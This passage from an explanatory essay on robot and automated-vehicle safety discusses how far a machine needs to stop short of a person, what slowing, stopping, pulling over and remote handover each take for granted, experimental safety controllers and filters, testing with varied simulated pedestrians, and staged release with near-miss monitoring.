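The calculation fails if the worker approaches much faster than 1.6 meters per second. At 2.62 meters per second, the average for runners in the Glasgow experiment, she would cover 1.44 meters before the arm stopped. Even if sensor delays and measurement errors used up none of the 0.25-meter allowance, she would reach the arm while it was still moving at about 0.3 meters per second.

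Some designers assume that people move slower than 1.6 meters per second. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 meters per second because the workspace is small. Given its robot's reaction and stopping times, the lower speed shortens the required distance by 18 centimeters. That speed may be reasonable for a worker who has no room to take a step, but a hand can move faster than the rest of the body.

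The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 ISO specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, includes material from it. They note that Part 1 of the standard does not cover service robots meant to interact with the public. According to ISO's description, Part 2 excludes places where the public has access. A designer who uses the 1.6 figure for a delivery robot is therefore applying an assumption about workers to children and runners.

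### What each fallback takes for granted

A fallback is the action an agent takes when it no longer trusts its normal plan. Slowing early is usually the best first fallback because it leaves every other action available. Suppose the woman at the curb steps out when the car is 15 meters away, and the car takes half a second to start braking at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, it hits her at about 32 km/h. From 30 km/h, it stops almost 6 meters short. Driving the last 50 meters at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes 2.4 seconds longer.

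Slowing also leaves more time to steer. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) estimates that a car needs between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds before a collision to steer around an obstacle, and a faster car reaches the obstacle sooner. But slowing also relies on other people responding safely. If the woman takes it as an invitation to cross, the car must be ready to stop completely, because slowing and then speeding up again could be more dangerous to her than never slowing.

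Stopping is safe only if a stationary vehicle does little harm. Regulations use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach after a failure. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, warn that this is only the least risky state available and may not be safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a vehicle has to assess its surroundings to minimize risk, so stopping without assessing them may be unsafe.

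*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which stopping caused problems. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood and blocked narrow streets. In 2026, an automated vehicle in Austin, Texas, reportedly stopped in the way of an ambulance crew responding to a fatal shooting. The collection relies on news reports and public records, so it can't show how often stopping causes such problems.

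Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a walking humanoid can't stop safely by cutting its power, because it would fall and could injure someone nearby. Their robot comes to a standstill and keeps its balance. The safety of this stop depends on the balancing software, which has no safety certification, unlike the sensors and controller that order the stop.

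A car can pull over safely only if it correctly identifies what is around and underneath it, which the Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco failed to do. When a car can't rule out that it has hit a person, staying put is usually safer than moving to the curb. But in heavy, fast traffic with nobody near the car, the shoulder may be much safer than the lane. The car therefore has to choose between these fallbacks using the same perception system that may have caused the problem.

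Handing control to a person relies on that person being alert, understanding the situation and having enough time. In Tempe, the operator was watching her phone. A remote operator who needs 5 seconds to understand a scene can't help when someone suddenly steps into the road, because a car at 50 km/h travels 69 meters in that time. Remote help is more useful once the car has stopped, but Kröger and Brettin expect errors even then, because an operator may have several vehicles to monitor, have incomplete data and have to act suddenly after a long quiet period. They add that regulations describe how a car should reach a minimal risk condition in much more detail than how it should leave one.

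### Experiments with safety controllers around people

Recent experiments mostly compare ways of slowing, stopping and moving aside. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot arm repeating a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near a worker whose movements had been recorded. The standard controller assumed that the worker would approach at a constant speed, and slowed or stopped the arm without changing its path. The two new controllers also used the worker's measured acceleration to predict how close the worker and the arm would come while the arm braked. One could move the arm freely out of the way, while the other slowed it and allowed only small changes to its path.

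| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or stop on a fixed path | 41 | 100% |
| Move aside freely | 994 | 63% |
| Slow and move aside a little | 789 | 93% |

The standard controller took about six minutes per lap, compared with 19 seconds for the one that slowed the arm and moved it a little. The controller that let the arm move freely was fastest, but the arm swung into the worker's space. These figures measure productivity and accuracy, not how often each controller let the arm come too close. The worker was a recording and couldn't react to the arm. In a live test of the controller that made small changes to the path, the arm backed away when a person approached quickly. Sometimes it was still moving toward the person when it was closer than the minimum distance, because it couldn't reverse at once.

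A learned controller can fail in the opposite way, by continuing to move when it should wait. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a wheeled service robot in simulation to cross a 10-meter-square room among walking people. In 30,000 test runs, the robot ran out of time in fewer than 0.5 percent of runs at every crowd size, so freezing was rare. But it collided with a pedestrian in 4.5 percent of runs with five people and 17.4 percent with ten.

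The training penalties may explain part of this. The robot lost 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time, whereas the braking threshold weights a collision far more heavily than a delay. Malmir and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing the two equally reduces safety. Some collisions might still have happened with a heavier penalty, because the simulated people can walk into a stopped robot.

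A separate safety filter could catch some of these errors by overriding a planner's unsafe commands. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tested one on a robot whose planner always ordered it to drive straight ahead. The filter made the robot slow down and wait for a person crossing in a library. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed a robot's path in ten trials, and a learned filter prevented a collision every time. With only ten trials, the true collision rate could be as high as about 26 percent. The study also tested no other method under the same conditions.

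Even a safe stop can make people uneasy. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), some participants took a robot's stop as a sign of hesitation and reported more discomfort. A robot that slows gradually might avoid this, but none of these experiments compared slowing, stopping, pulling over and handing over control around the same people.

### Testing with different kinds of simulated people

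In a closed-loop test, the agent acts on its predictions, and people, real or simulated, can respond. Testing with only one kind of simulated person can hide a dangerous mistake, as with the robot car that was safe around cooperative drivers but hit distracted ones. Malmir and colleagues cite research which found that the human model used in training markedly changes how a robot behaves. Test engineers should therefore simulate people who respond in different ways, including some who make room, some who don't react, some who run, some who turn back and some who step out because they expect the agent to stop. At least some of these simulated people should be based on a different model from the one used in training.

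The tests should also vary the agent's speed and record who caused each collision. For example, *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) tests a robot among simulated people who can react to it, at seven top speeds from 0.2 to 2.0 meters per second, and counts active and passive collisions separately.

Finding enough computing time is probably much easier than making the simulated people realistic. To show with 95 percent confidence that the collision rate is below one in a thousand, a test needs about 3,000 runs without a collision. With eight kinds of simulated people, that makes 24,000 runs, fewer than Malmir and colleagues carried out. However, no number of runs can reveal a habit that nobody has put into the simulation.

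Physical tests are slower, but they can reveal which protections work. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes testing a humanoid robot in a laboratory before using it in a public library. The robot's camera detected most test objects but had no safety rating, so its certified protection came from its bumper, which works only after contact. IEEE's 2022 overview lists simulation, closed courses and public roads as ways to check a vehicle's assumptions, but the standard sets no pass mark for any of them, so developers have to set their own before they see the results.

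### Releasing and recalibrating the agent

The main reason to release software in stages is to limit how many people a new fault can harm. Suppose a fault causes a collision every 100,000 miles. If 50 cars each drive 200 miles a day, they will have one such collision in ten days on average, while a fleet of 1,000 would have 20. Staged release also delays any benefits of the new software, and a small fleet can't rule out rare faults. Cruise's highest estimate for its post-collision error was one collision in 10 million miles, and 50 cars would need almost three years to drive that far.

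Near misses provide evidence sooner than collisions do. If a near miss happens every 10,000 miles and a collision every million, a million miles of driving will produce about 100 near misses and one collision. If a software change doubles both rates, engineers will be able to detect the increase in near misses long before the increase in collisions. This works only if near misses and collisions rise together, which engineers have to check.

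Engineers also have to define a near miss carefully. A common measure is time to collision, which Malmir and colleagues calculate by dividing the gap between the robot and a person by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a car at 50 km/h that is 20 meters from the woman at the curb, the result is less than 1.5 seconds even if the car will pass her safely, so a count based on this measure would include almost everyone near the road. If engineers instead extrapolate both paths, they will miss her until she moves. It would help to also record hard braking and sudden changes in her movement, but someone would have to review many of the cases, and storing video of pedestrians raises privacy concerns.

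Monitoring has to continue after a repair. Most of the school-bus incidents that led NHTSA to open its latest query reportedly happened after Waymo had fully deployed its fix. A repair can also change how people respond to the car, so error data from before the repair may no longer apply.

For the same reason, engineers should recalibrate safety margins after each change in how the agent acts. The evidence comes mainly from simulations, in which margins based on old data failed once the car drove closer to a pedestrian. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses records of where workers stand to propose new safety zones for a robot arm, and compares them with the old zones on cost, cycle time and use of space. If smaller zones lead workers to stand closer, those records will no longer be accurate. The factory can track the workers again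 for a few weeks at little cost. For a car with an allowed failure rate of one in a thousand, the method described earlier would need about 1.5 million runs before each update. A developer who can't collect that much data could make smaller changes to the car's behavior and keep a separate speed limit in place while new data come in.
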